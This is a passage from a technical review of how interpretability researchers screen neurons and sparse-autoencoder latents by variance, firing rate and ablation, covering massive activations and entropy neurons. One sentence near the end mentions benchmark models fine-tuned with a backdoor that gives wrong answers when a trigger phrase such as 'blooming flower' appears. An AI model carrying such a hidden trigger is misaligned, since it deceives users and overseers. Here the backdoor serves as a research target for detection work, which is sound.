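In Asiaee's unmodified networks, the two scores performed about equally well. With half of the ResNet's units kept, accuracy was 53.4% under the logit score and 52.6% under variance, and with three-quarters kept it was 67.0% and 67.2%. The gap was wider when Asiaee computed the scores from only five of the ten image classes in the convolutional network's dataset, then tested on all ten. KL divergence, which measures how far the reduced network's output probabilities were from the full network's, was 0.47 under the logit score and 0.62 under variance. Probing datasets often cover a narrow range of text, so this result is a reason to prefer the logit score even in a network that hasn't been rescaled.

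More evidence comes from pruning, the removal of units to make a model smaller. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) remove the lowest-variance MLP neurons from image models and add the neurons' average contribution to the next bias, which amounts to mean ablation. Removing 20% of the MLP neurons in DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 80.9% without retraining. Removing half lowered it to 66.4%, compared with 53.2% when they chose neurons by SNIP, a gradient-based score, and 0.4% when they chose by weight size.

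Much of this success depends on adding the means back. When they removed half the neurons by variance without that correction, accuracy fell to 26.0%. They call variance the optimal criterion under mean replacement, but their argument concerns error in the hidden activations, where an error in a neuron with tiny outgoing weights counts as much as an error in one with large weights.

In *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023), An, Zhao and colleagues compared plain variance with weighted variance, which multiplies the variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights. They pruned LLaMA-7B by 50% and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. Perplexity rose from 12.6 in the intact model to 33.3 with plain variance and 31.8 with weighted variance. They also tried three other ways of dividing the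 cuts among layers and modules. Weighted variance did better in two and slightly worse in the third (57.6 against 55.4). Weighting therefore seems to help a little, although how they divided the cuts mattered more. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) still uses the weighted score.

An older result is less favourable to variance. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, 2018) studied translation models built from LSTMs, a recurrent design that was standard before transformers. They ranked neurons by variance and, separately, by each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model trained for the same task. The two top-50 lists overlapped by less than 10%.

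They then set neurons to zero in ranked order and measured the BLEU score, which rates overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. Zeroing the top 50 neurons on the correlation list lowered the score by 15–20 points. Zeroing neurons in order of variance lowered it less, whether they started from the highest variance or the lowest. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) also found large losses in a companion study, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, when they erased the neurons that correlate most strongly across models.

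Variance thus predicted ablation damage poorly in those translation models. The test was somewhat unfair, though, because variance corresponds to mean ablation and the experiment used zero ablation. The experiment is also weak evidence about transformers, for which the pruning results are better evidence.

### Filtering before standardising

Before fitting a probe with an L1 penalty, researchers often standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty treats all units alike. Every unit that varies at all then has a variance of exactly 1, so a variance filter applied after this step cannot rank these units. A threshold below 1 keeps them all, a threshold above 1 discards them all, and a rule that drops the lowest quarter selects units based on rounding error.

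The filter therefore has to come first, as it did in the pipeline of Feldman and colleagues.

An and colleagues standardise the scores instead, which does not cause this problem. Typical scores differ greatly between layers, so a single threshold could remove every unit from one layer and none from another. They subtract the layer's average score from each unit's score and divide by the standard deviation of the layer's scores. This makes layers comparable and preserves the ranking within each one.

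### Principal components with little variance

Some researchers filter directions instead of units. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Keeping only the top few components is a variance filter in rotated coordinates. The statistician Ian Jolliffe warned in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (1982) that components with small variance can be as important for predicting an outcome as those with large variance.

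For example, let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z be an unrelated fluctuation with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. Two neurons have activations z + y and z − y. The top principal component is their sum divided by √2, which equals √2z and has a variance of 200. The other is their difference divided by √2, which equals √2y and has a variance of 2. Dropping the second component removes about 1% of the variance but all the information about the label. A variance filter on the neurons themselves would keep both, since each has a variance of 101.

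Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found the same problem in trained networks. They trained small MLPs to output two independent properties of 32 binary inputs, with one output for each property. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of one network, its accuracy stayed perfect on the easy property but fell to chance on the hard one.

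The network nevertheless relied on the low-variance signal. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann computed the average difference in activations between inputs with and without the hard property, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer about the hard property for every input, and left its answers about the easy property unchanged unless the edit was extremely large. The edits could be smaller than those needed to flip its answers about the easy property.

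Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when training began with the hard property. Properties that were rare in the training data also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. The researchers found broadly similar patterns in transformers. In one set of image experiments, however, shape took up more variance than colour in residual networks, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of optimiser and dropout also reversed the pattern.

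A variance filter on individual units would not necessarily remove the hard property, because the units that encoded it usually varied even more with the easy property, which could lift them over the threshold. The risk is probably greater for SAE latents. An SAE ideally gives each property its own latent, so a latent for a weakly represented property has no other source of variance. Lampinen and colleagues add that SAEs may neglect such properties even before any filtering, since training rewards reconstruction of high-variance features.

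Rare firing lowers a latent's variance too. A latent that fires at strength v on a share p of tokens has a variance of p(1 − p)v², which is about 0.1 for a latent that fires at strength 10 on one token in 1,000. A latent that fluctuates across all tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25 and would outrank it, even if the rare latent has a large effect whenever it fires.

### How often language-model probes use variance filters

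There are few documented cases of variance filtering in neural networks. Of the pipelines described earlier, two for language models check variance, but they remove only constant latents. Another, for an image classifier, drops the quarter of neurons with the lowest variance. The practice is much better established in genomics, where researchers filter genes by variance before testing them.

Studies of language models filter by activation level or frequency more often than by variance. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which looks for language-specific neurons, drops those whose activity does not exceed the 95th percentile in any language. *Truth Neurons* (2025) keeps neurons whose activation exceeds a set percentage of the maximum value in a large enough share of examples. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which compares language models using SAE features, ignores features with fewer than ten non-zero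 activations. Any of these filters can keep a unit whose activation varies little or drop one whose activation varies a lot.

The closest thing to a variance filter on language-model neurons may be a manual one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits, the sets of units that together produce a behaviour, and removes twelve neurons by hand because they are always active and seem to provide no task-specific information. The tracing method had included these neurons in its circuits on every dataset, which suggests that the model uses them, even though they may well be useless for telling tasks apart.

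### Choosing the threshold

If the probe only has to predict, a variance filter should remove constant units and nothing else. But saving activations in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can turn a small but real signal into a constant, because the values it can represent near 5 are about 0.03 apart. Computing the variance as the average square minus the squared average is unreliable for units with a large mean, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Berisha and colleagues use Welford's algorithm, which avoids this problem by updating the mean and the sum of squared deviations with each new example.

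A researcher who wants to keep causally important units should rank all units by their variance times the squared norm of their outgoing weights. The weights are already available, so this takes almost no extra computation. The researcher should compute the variance across individual tokens, on the kind of text that the later interventions will use. Averaging activations over each passage before computing the variance would shrink it for units that fire only occasionally.

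The variance should also be measured after the nonlinearity, because a neuron's input can vary between −10 and −5 while its output stays close to zero. When Berisha and colleagues ranked neurons by variance before the nonlinearity rather than after, the accuracy of their half-pruned network dropped from 66.4% to 0.4%.

Discarding a fixed percentage of units is a poor way to set the threshold, because scores are usually very uneven. In DeiT-Base, nearly 60% of the neurons accounted for only 10% of the total variance. A better method is to discard the lowest-scoring units until their combined score reaches a small share of the layer's total, such as 1%.

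But adding individual scores gives the correct total only if the units do not interact. Suppose 100 discarded neurons each have a score of 0.01, rise and fall together, and write in the same direction. Their scores sum to 1, but replacing all 100 with their means produces an average squared change of 100. Interactions were substantial in Asiaee's convolutional network, where entries for pairs of different units made up about 85% of the curvature matrix by norm.

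For an MLP layer, the researcher can use the saved activations to measure the combined change. For each token, they multiply each discarded neuron's deviation from its mean by that neuron's column of W₂, add the resulting vectors and take the squared length of the sum. If this squared length, averaged over tokens, is much larger than the sum of the individual scores, the threshold is too high.

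## Handling near-constant and very large activations

A variance filter is least reliable for units whose activations are very large but hardly depend on the text. Such a unit can have the highest variance in its layer or none at all, depending on which tokens the researcher samples, so its variance doesn't indicate how much the model relies on it. Ablation results can also conflict, since zero ablation can severely degrade the model's performance while mean ablation of the same unit changes nothing.

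### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "massive activations" for residual-stream activations that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude at their layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations at one layer, of which at most four were massive.

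Massive activations occur in the same few dimensions whatever the text, and only at certain tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token in the text and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at punctuation and at some words, such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B, they appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay almost unchanged until layer 30.

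Massive activations vary little relative to their size. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar stability in Qwen3-4B, which doesn't add a special start token to its input. At the token with the massive activation, the residual-stream vector pointed in nearly the same direction for every input.

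Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP layer. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the layer's output becomes massive. If the coordinate has ordinary variance, a variance filter could drop it and keep the dimensions whose massive values it controls.

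### Why zero ablation and mean ablation disagree

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to fixed values at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run as usual. The table gives perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
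|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

The model depends on these activations being large, but not on their small variations from text to text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input. Much of their effect comes through attention. Once massive activations appear, most of the attention weight at each token goes to the tokens that have them, which adds a nearly constant term to the attention output. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit bias terms in the attention layers, the models didn't develop massive activations.

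The ablation results also show that variance can be a poor measure of mean-ablation damage. A standard deviation of 141 is a variance of about 20,000, compared with about 0.1 for a median-sized activation, yet removing that variation did no measurable harm. Normalisation probably explains this. Each later layer divides the vector by its overall size before using it, and at these tokens the massive entries account for nearly all of that size, so a 5% change in them mostly cancels out.

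Zero and mean ablation usually disagree less than they do in GPT-2. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the performance drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.766 in Gemma. The correlation was lower in GPT-2 and nearly perfect in some other models.

"Mean ablation" is also ambiguous, because the mean can be taken over all tokens or only over those where the massive activation occurs. Sun and colleagues used only the tokens where it occurs. If a unit equals 1,000 at the first of 128 tokens and 0 elsewhere, its mean over all tokens is about 7.8, so replacing 1,000 with that mean is almost the same as zero ablation.

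*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position. It does not ablate the first position, even in zero ablation, because the activation there doesn't depend on the input. A unit whose activation is massive only at the first token would therefore seem harmless to remove under both mean and zero ablation. If only one prompt in the dataset reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so mean ablation changes nothing at that position.

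### How the choice of tokens changes the variance

The unit that equals 1,000 at the first of 128 tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of

(1/128)(127/128)(1,000²) ≈ 7,750.

If the researcher excludes the first token of each text, the unit's variance is exactly 0, so the filter removes it as a constant, although it ranks the same unit in the same model near the top when the first token is included. The variance also depends on text length, and with the first token included it falls to about 1,950 for 512-token texts.

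Averaging over each passage creates a different problem, because the unit's average is 1,000 divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the French passages all have 160 tokens and the English ones 128. The unit then averages 6.25 on French and 7.8 on English, and a marginal screen that adjusts for scale would rank it as a perfect French detector, even though its average differs only because of passage length. Taking the maximum instead gives 1,000 for every passage, which makes the unit constant.

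The effect is just as large in real models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan examined the residual stream halfway through ten language models. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, which they attribute to massive activations. They recomputed this share without the first token. Separately, they replaced each vector's PC1 component with its average over all tokens, or with its average at the same position, and measured the model's loss.

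| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first token excluded | Loss, unedited | Loss, all-token mean | Loss, same-position mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token accounted for nearly all of PC1's dominance, and the same-position mean did almost no damage. In Qwen-2.5-7B, excluding the first token made hardly any difference, and even the same-position mean was very harmful. Qwen's other massive activations probably occur at positions that vary from text to text, so an average by position is wrong for most of them.

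Excluding the first token therefore does not always work. In Llama-3.1-8B, it stopped working when Delisle and Tan ran the model without its usual start marker, and PC1 still held 91% of the variance after the exclusion. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1 held 67% after they dropped the first position of the array, but only 15% after they also dropped all special tokens. Padding can shift the start marker away from the first position, so finding the marker by its token ID is safer. A more general check is to plot the size of the residual-stream vector at each token and look for extreme values.

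The tokens used for screening should also match those used to train any SAE involved. Qwen Scope, a released set of SAEs, was trained with extremely large activations removed. On unfiltered text, one of these SAEs at layer 7 had a squared reconstruction error of 102% of the total variance, worse than predicting the average activation every time. Removing the largest 0.8% of activations cut the error to 24%.

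### SAE latents that cancel each other out

Massive activations can also distort a ranking of SAE latents by ablation. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on each model, changing only the random seed. TopK SAEs keep the largest latents at each token, in this case 64, instead of penalising their size. Delisle and Tan zeroed each latent in the SAE's reconstruction and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose. They counted a latent as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run.

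In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Zeroing a single latent could raise perplexity by 17%.

Each run learns different latents because an SAE can reconstruct PC1 in many ways. Suppose it has to produce the vector (1,000, 0), where the first coordinate lies along PC1. One latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 1,000 is enough. But two latents with directions of about (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98), each with activation 2,500, work equally well because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training favors neither solution, and countless other pairs would also work.

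Zeroing one of the pair leaves (500, 2,450), an error of about 2,500. Zeroing both leaves (0, 0), an error of 1,000. Removing one latent does more damage than removing both because the remaining latent has a large component that the removed one was canceling. The ablation effect is real, but it results from how this SAE happened to divide the signal.

Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This left the SAE's reconstruction of PC1 intact, but the total damage was still 97.5% of that from full ablation in GPT-2 and 92.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It was only 71.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, so cancellation doesn't explain everything there.

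Other importance scores had the same problem. In GPT-2, only 4% of the top 50 latents by mean ablation recurred, and 12.5% of the top 50 by gradient times activation (an absolute-value form of attribution). In Gemma-2-9B, 92% of the top 50 by zero ablation recurred, but only 16% of the top 50 by gradient times activation. These results weaken the case for using attribution to screen latents, at least in TopK SAEs trained on raw activations.

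Delisle and Tan also replaced a latent's activation with random samples of its other activations. When they did this only at tokens where the latent was already active, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Avoiding zero as the replacement value is therefore not enough.

### Two corrections

The first correction, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, requires training a new SAE. They subtracted the PC1 component from each activation vector, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the component back to the reconstruction. The share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2. Across the affected models, it rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction error outside PC1 fell by 0.8–33.9%.

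The second correction works on an existing SAE. The researcher computes the squared cosine similarity between each latent's direction and PC1, and excludes latents at 0.01 or above from the ranking. This removed 0.7–3.9% of active latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, computing the ranking without the loss at the first position worked almost as well, raising the share that recurred to 70%. That method is unlikely to help as much in a model such as Qwen-2.5-7B.

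The latents selected after the second correction had much smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, zeroing one of the top 50 raised the loss by 0.013 on average, down from 0.097. But they were more useful for controlling the model. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and edited them to switch the model between "is" and "are". Edits to latents from the original rankings never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, while edits to those from the corrected rankings succeeded 9%, 32% and 4% of the time. Neither set worked in Pythia-160M.

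An L1 penalty largely prevents the problem during training. In the example, the single latent has a total activation of 1,000 and the cancelling pair has 5,000, so a penalty on size favours the single latent. Adding an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the recurring share from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

Massive activations matter much less for prediction. Delisle and Tan fitted 20-latent probes to four text-classification datasets, and bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. A probe on GPT-2's full residual stream had 80.0% accuracy with or without PC1, while a probe on PC1 alone had 38.2%, about the same as guessing. A screen for prediction can therefore discard PC1 safely, but a screen for causal importance should test it as a separate unit, because the model still depends on PC1 even when the latents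 that reconstruct it are dropped from the ranking.

### Rogue dimensions

Researchers had noticed a related mismatch before anyone named massive activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied the cosine similarity between pairs of token vectors u and v, to which dimension i contributes

u_i v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖).

In GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the average similarity. In the most extreme case, layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of it. The rogue dimensions were especially sensitive to the first position and to full stops, two of the places where massive activations occur.

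They then set each dimension to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in the model's predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity made almost no difference. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones, but far less than expected from their share of the similarity. A screen based on size or variance would still rank them first.

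This seems to conflict with the collapse that Sun and colleagues observed, but the experiments differed in two ways. Sun and colleagues intervened in early layers, while Timkey and van Schijndel intervened near the end, where massive activations tend to shrink and few layers remain to use them. Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed each dimension by setting its scale and shift parameters in the normalisation step to zero. The dimension therefore still contributed to the number by which that step divides the whole vector, and could still affect the other dimensions that way.

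### Entropy neurons

Some MLP neurons affect the output mainly through the division in the final LayerNorm. Models such as GPT-2 apply this step before computing the logits, subtracting the mean of the residual stream vector's coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. A neuron that makes the vector larger therefore shrinks everything else in it. Suppose two possible next words have logits of 6 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 98%. If a neuron doubles the divisor without contributing to either logit, the logits become 3 and 1, and the first word remains the model's prediction but its probability falls to 88%.

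*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that entropy neurons work this way. The unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, maps about a dozen of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions to nearly zero. Entropy neurons have large outgoing weights that point almost entirely in those directions, so they add to the vector's size while hardly affecting any logit directly. Stolfo and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

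To separate the two routes, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the divisor fixed, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect. On repeated text, where the model becomes very confident, stopping one of these neurons from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) by up to 70%.

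A screen that multiplies each neuron's outgoing weights by the unembedding would give these neurons scores near zero and drop them. Weighting variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights is safer, since it counts everything the neuron adds to the residual stream. Attribution can also detect them, but only if the gradient includes LayerNorm's divisor, which researchers often treat as a constant to simplify the calculation.

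Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm's varying divisor with a constant in GPT-2 models, then fine-tuned the models to adapt. Mean-ablating three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the modified version. The effect was also weaker in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact, so fine-tuning may explain part of the change.

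Baroni and colleagues found that direct-effect scores are inaccurate for ordinary components too. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimates of an attention head's direct effect that held the divisor fixed were off by an average of 49% of the true value. The modified models also lost the unusually large vectors at the first token, which suggests these too are connected to normalisation. The team had added a training penalty on differences in vector size, but the large vectors also disappeared without it.

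Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which push predictions towards or away from overall word frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) attributes this behaviour to a single direction in the unembedding, which it recovers without running the model. If many neurons each contribute a little along that direction, a screen that scores them one at a time could drop them all.

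Entropy neurons are easier to protect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest outgoing weights, then selects the ten whose direct effects vary least across the vocabulary. This requires only the model's weights. The selected neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so a list made for a base model should mostly work for its chat version. The method always returns ten neurons, however many entropy neurons the model has. A researcher can check each one by ablating it with and without holding the normalization divisor fixed, then exempt the confirmed neurons from screening.

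## Setting activation thresholds and firing-rate limits

Researchers screen SAE latents by firing rate more often than by variance. A lower limit removes dead and rarely firing latents, and an upper limit removes latents active on a large share of tokens. MLP neurons in current models also need a magnitude threshold. Their activations are almost never exactly zero, so researchers must decide what counts as active before they can calculate a firing rate.

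### The lower limit

The reasons for a lower limit are mostly practical. If a latent never fires in the data, its column is all zeros, so no probe can use it and ablating it changes nothing. If it fires only a few times, its class means depend on one or two passages, and the researcher has too few examples to tell what it responds to.

Published minimum firing rates differ by more than a factor of ten. One definition of a dead latent, given by Barez and colleagues, uses a cutoff of 0.01%, or 200 firings in 2 million tokens. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for writing fluent text that activates chosen latents, discarded latents that fired on less than 0.001% of tokens (20 firings in 2 million) or more than 2%, because results for latents that are nearly always on or off could be hard to interpret. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian,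 Tian and Hu, 2025) required 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, a rate of about 0.00075%.

The same limit is stricter for a wider SAE. An SAE with M latents, L of which are active on a typical token, has an average firing rate of L/M. One SAE that Tian and colleagues studied has about 1 million latents and about 107 active per token, so its average rate is about 0.01%. This average is probably above the median because a few latents fire often, in which case a limit of 0.01% would remove most of the latents. With 16,000 latents and the same number active, the average would be about 0.65%. Graham and colleagues allowed for width when they sorted latents by firing rate, defining "low" as below 0.1% in an SAE with 16,000 latents and below 0.012% in one eight times as wide.

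Counts near the limit are also noisy. If firings are independent, a latent with an expected count of 15 reaches 15 only about 53% of the time. It needs an expected count of about 22 to pass 95% of the time. Real firings tend to come in bursts, because a topic fills one passage and is absent from the next, so the counts are usually noisier.

### A second test on shortened text

Tian and colleagues measured how reliably a latent fires on text that resembles its activating examples. They gave those examples to a language model, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how often the latent fired on them. As a second filter before this test, they cut each example down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side, and kept the latent only if it still fired on at least 90% of the shortened examples.

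This second filter removed far more latents than the first. It excluded about 35% of latents on average in the SAEs from SAEBench, which have 4,000 to 65,000 latents. In Gemma Scope, a released set of SAEs for Gemma models, it excluded 51% at a width of 65,000, and the share rose with each doubling to 59%, 67%, 73% and 79% at 1 million. Tian and colleagues started with 2,500 latents per Gemma Scope SAE, and on average between 2,278 and 2,438 reached the second filter, so the first filter's requirement of 15 examples seems to have removed less than a tenth.

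So most of the excluded latents fired often enough, but probably needed more than ten tokens of earlier context. For example, a latent that fires only after several sentences of French could be excluded, although it may detect French better than a latent that fires on the word "le", which would pass. Tian and colleagues warn that their filters bias the analysis toward common latents and simpler ones.

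The second filter made sense for their purpose, since without it they could have mistaken the effect of shortening the text for poor sensitivity. But it also changed which latents they measured. Across 112 SAEs from SAEBench, they report that average sensitivity rose from 0.830 before the filter to 0.983 after it. Used as a screen before a probe, the filter would remove latents for a property unrelated to the label or the model's output.

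A latent's firing rate can also understate how common its concept is. In the SAE with 1 million latents, 1,347 latents passed both filters and had high interpretability scores, but 82 of them fired on at most half of the similar texts. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. If a latent fires on only a fifth of the text that contains its concept, a lower limit on firing rate screens it as if the concept were five times rarer than it is.

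### Rare latents with large effects

Suppose a latent fires once per 500,000 tokens. In 2 million tokens it has an expected 4 firings, so it almost certainly fails a requirement of 15. Its rate of 0.0002% is also a fifth of the ContextBench limit. Now suppose that zeroing it raises the loss by 5 nats whenever it fires (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). That is a very large effect, because it divides the probability of the correct token by about 148. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss rises by only

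5/500,000 = 0.00001 nats.

If a second latent fires on 20% of tokens and removing it raises the loss by 0.001 nats each time, the average increase is 0.0002 nats per token. That is 20 times the rare latent's average, although removing the second latent never noticeably damages any prediction. Replacing the firing-rate limit with an average ablation score would therefore still drop the rare latent. In a sample of only 100,000 tokens, there is also about an 82% chance that the rare latent never fires, which would make its measured effect exactly zero.

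The two measures are related by

average importance = firing rate × conditional importance,

where conditional importance is the mean effect per firing. The equation is exact for zero ablation of one latent, and attribution for zero ablation depends on the firing rate in the same way when averaged over all tokens.

To measure a unit's conditional importance, the researcher first has to find text where it fires. If it fires once per 500,000 tokens, collecting 15 firings with 95% probability takes about 11 million tokens, again assuming independence. This search needs only forward passes, and the slower ablations can then run on the 15 passages alone. The researcher could also construct the text. Graham and colleagues tested a method that uses gradients to swap tokens in a prompt. For 96% of the latents compared, it found text within a normal range of fluency that produced a higher peak activation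 than the strongest dataset examples. All of those latents had passed the 0.001% limit, though, so the method may work less well on rarer ones.

Conditional importance is a better measure than average importance when the behaviour of interest is rare. For example, ContextBench includes models fine-tuned to give wrong answers when the prompt contains a phrase such as "blooming flower". A latent that detects the phrase might hardly ever fire on ordinary text, but removing it might restore the correct answers. Conditional importance shouldn't replace average importance in every study, because used alone it could fill the candidate list with latents that each matter for one memorised sentence.

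Some evidence suggests that excluding rare latents helps prediction. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) restricted which latents could be active in each training batch, favouring those with consistent activity over those with rare, strong spikes. On Pythia-160M, this often made probes that used the top five latents more accurate, but modestly worsened reconstruction. Because they filtered during training, the remaining latents could adapt, which isn't possible when a researcher filters a finished SAE. Their synthetic test, designed to show which kinds of feature each method recovers, had not yet worked because the restricted SAEs trained poorly.

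### Dense latents and the upper limit

Researchers set an upper limit because latents that fire on a large share of tokens are hard to explain from examples and may be by-products of SAE training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are by-products of training. They removed the directions of one SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, so the density comes from the activations themselves.

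Many dense latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. One member is active when the activation vector points one way along a line, and the other when it points the opposite way. If one fires on 12% of tokens and the other on 8%, a fixed 10% limit removes one half of the signal and keeps the other. It is safer to identify such pairs first, then keep or discard both members.

Several kinds of dense latent have identifiable functions. At layer 25, 40% of the SAE's dense latents align with directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, as entropy neurons do. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that ablating some of these latents changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than ablating random latents did. The change shrank when they held the normalisation divisor fixed, as it does for entropy neurons.

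Another group of latents promotes or suppresses next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The latents for "R", "M" and "T" fire on 15–16% of tokens, while a narrower one for words beginning with "br" fires on 0.6%. The 2% limit in ContextBench would keep the "br" latent and drop the other three, although all four have the same kind of function.

A third group of latents, in the middle layers, seems to track whichever topic is active in a document. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which topic the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge labeled 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same document, and 53–80% when given examples from other documents. A probe trained across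 many documents would probably give these latents little weight, because they have no fixed meaning.

This is good evidence against treating every dense latent as noise, but it doesn't show that they all matter. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain fewer than half of them, and accept that some may be mixtures of sparser features. Their evidence for latents that track token position or parts of speech is correlational. They still object to training penalties that remove dense latents, and their objection applies equally to an upper firing-rate limit in a screen for causally important latents.

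The upper limit can also remove the latent that a probe is meant to find, if the researcher measures firing rates on the probing data. Suppose 0.5% of general web text is in French, and a latent fires on 90% of French tokens and nowhere else. Its firing rate is 0.45% on web text but 45% on a dataset that is half French, so a 2% limit would remove it only if rates were measured on the French-heavy dataset. The researcher should therefore apply the upper limit to firing rates measured on general text. For the lower limit, it makes sense to check rates on the probing data too, because a latent that rarely fires on general text may fire often on text with the property under study.

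### Counting a neuron as active above zero

For MLP neurons, the simplest rule is to count any activation above zero as a firing. Tang and colleagues built a widely used method for finding language-specific neurons on this rule in 2024. Let r_k be the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is above zero, and let q_k be r_k divided by the sum of these shares over all languages. The neuron's language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is

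−Σ q_k log q_k.

A low value means the neuron is active mostly in one or two languages. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Tang and colleagues also set a floor on r_k at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, then selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. The score uses language labels, so this is a marginal screen based on firing rates.

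The floor can be high. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to programming languages, it was 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. With a similar floor for human languages, a neuron whose activation is above zero on 40% of French tokens and on no tokens in any other language would be excluded, even though it has the lowest possible entropy.

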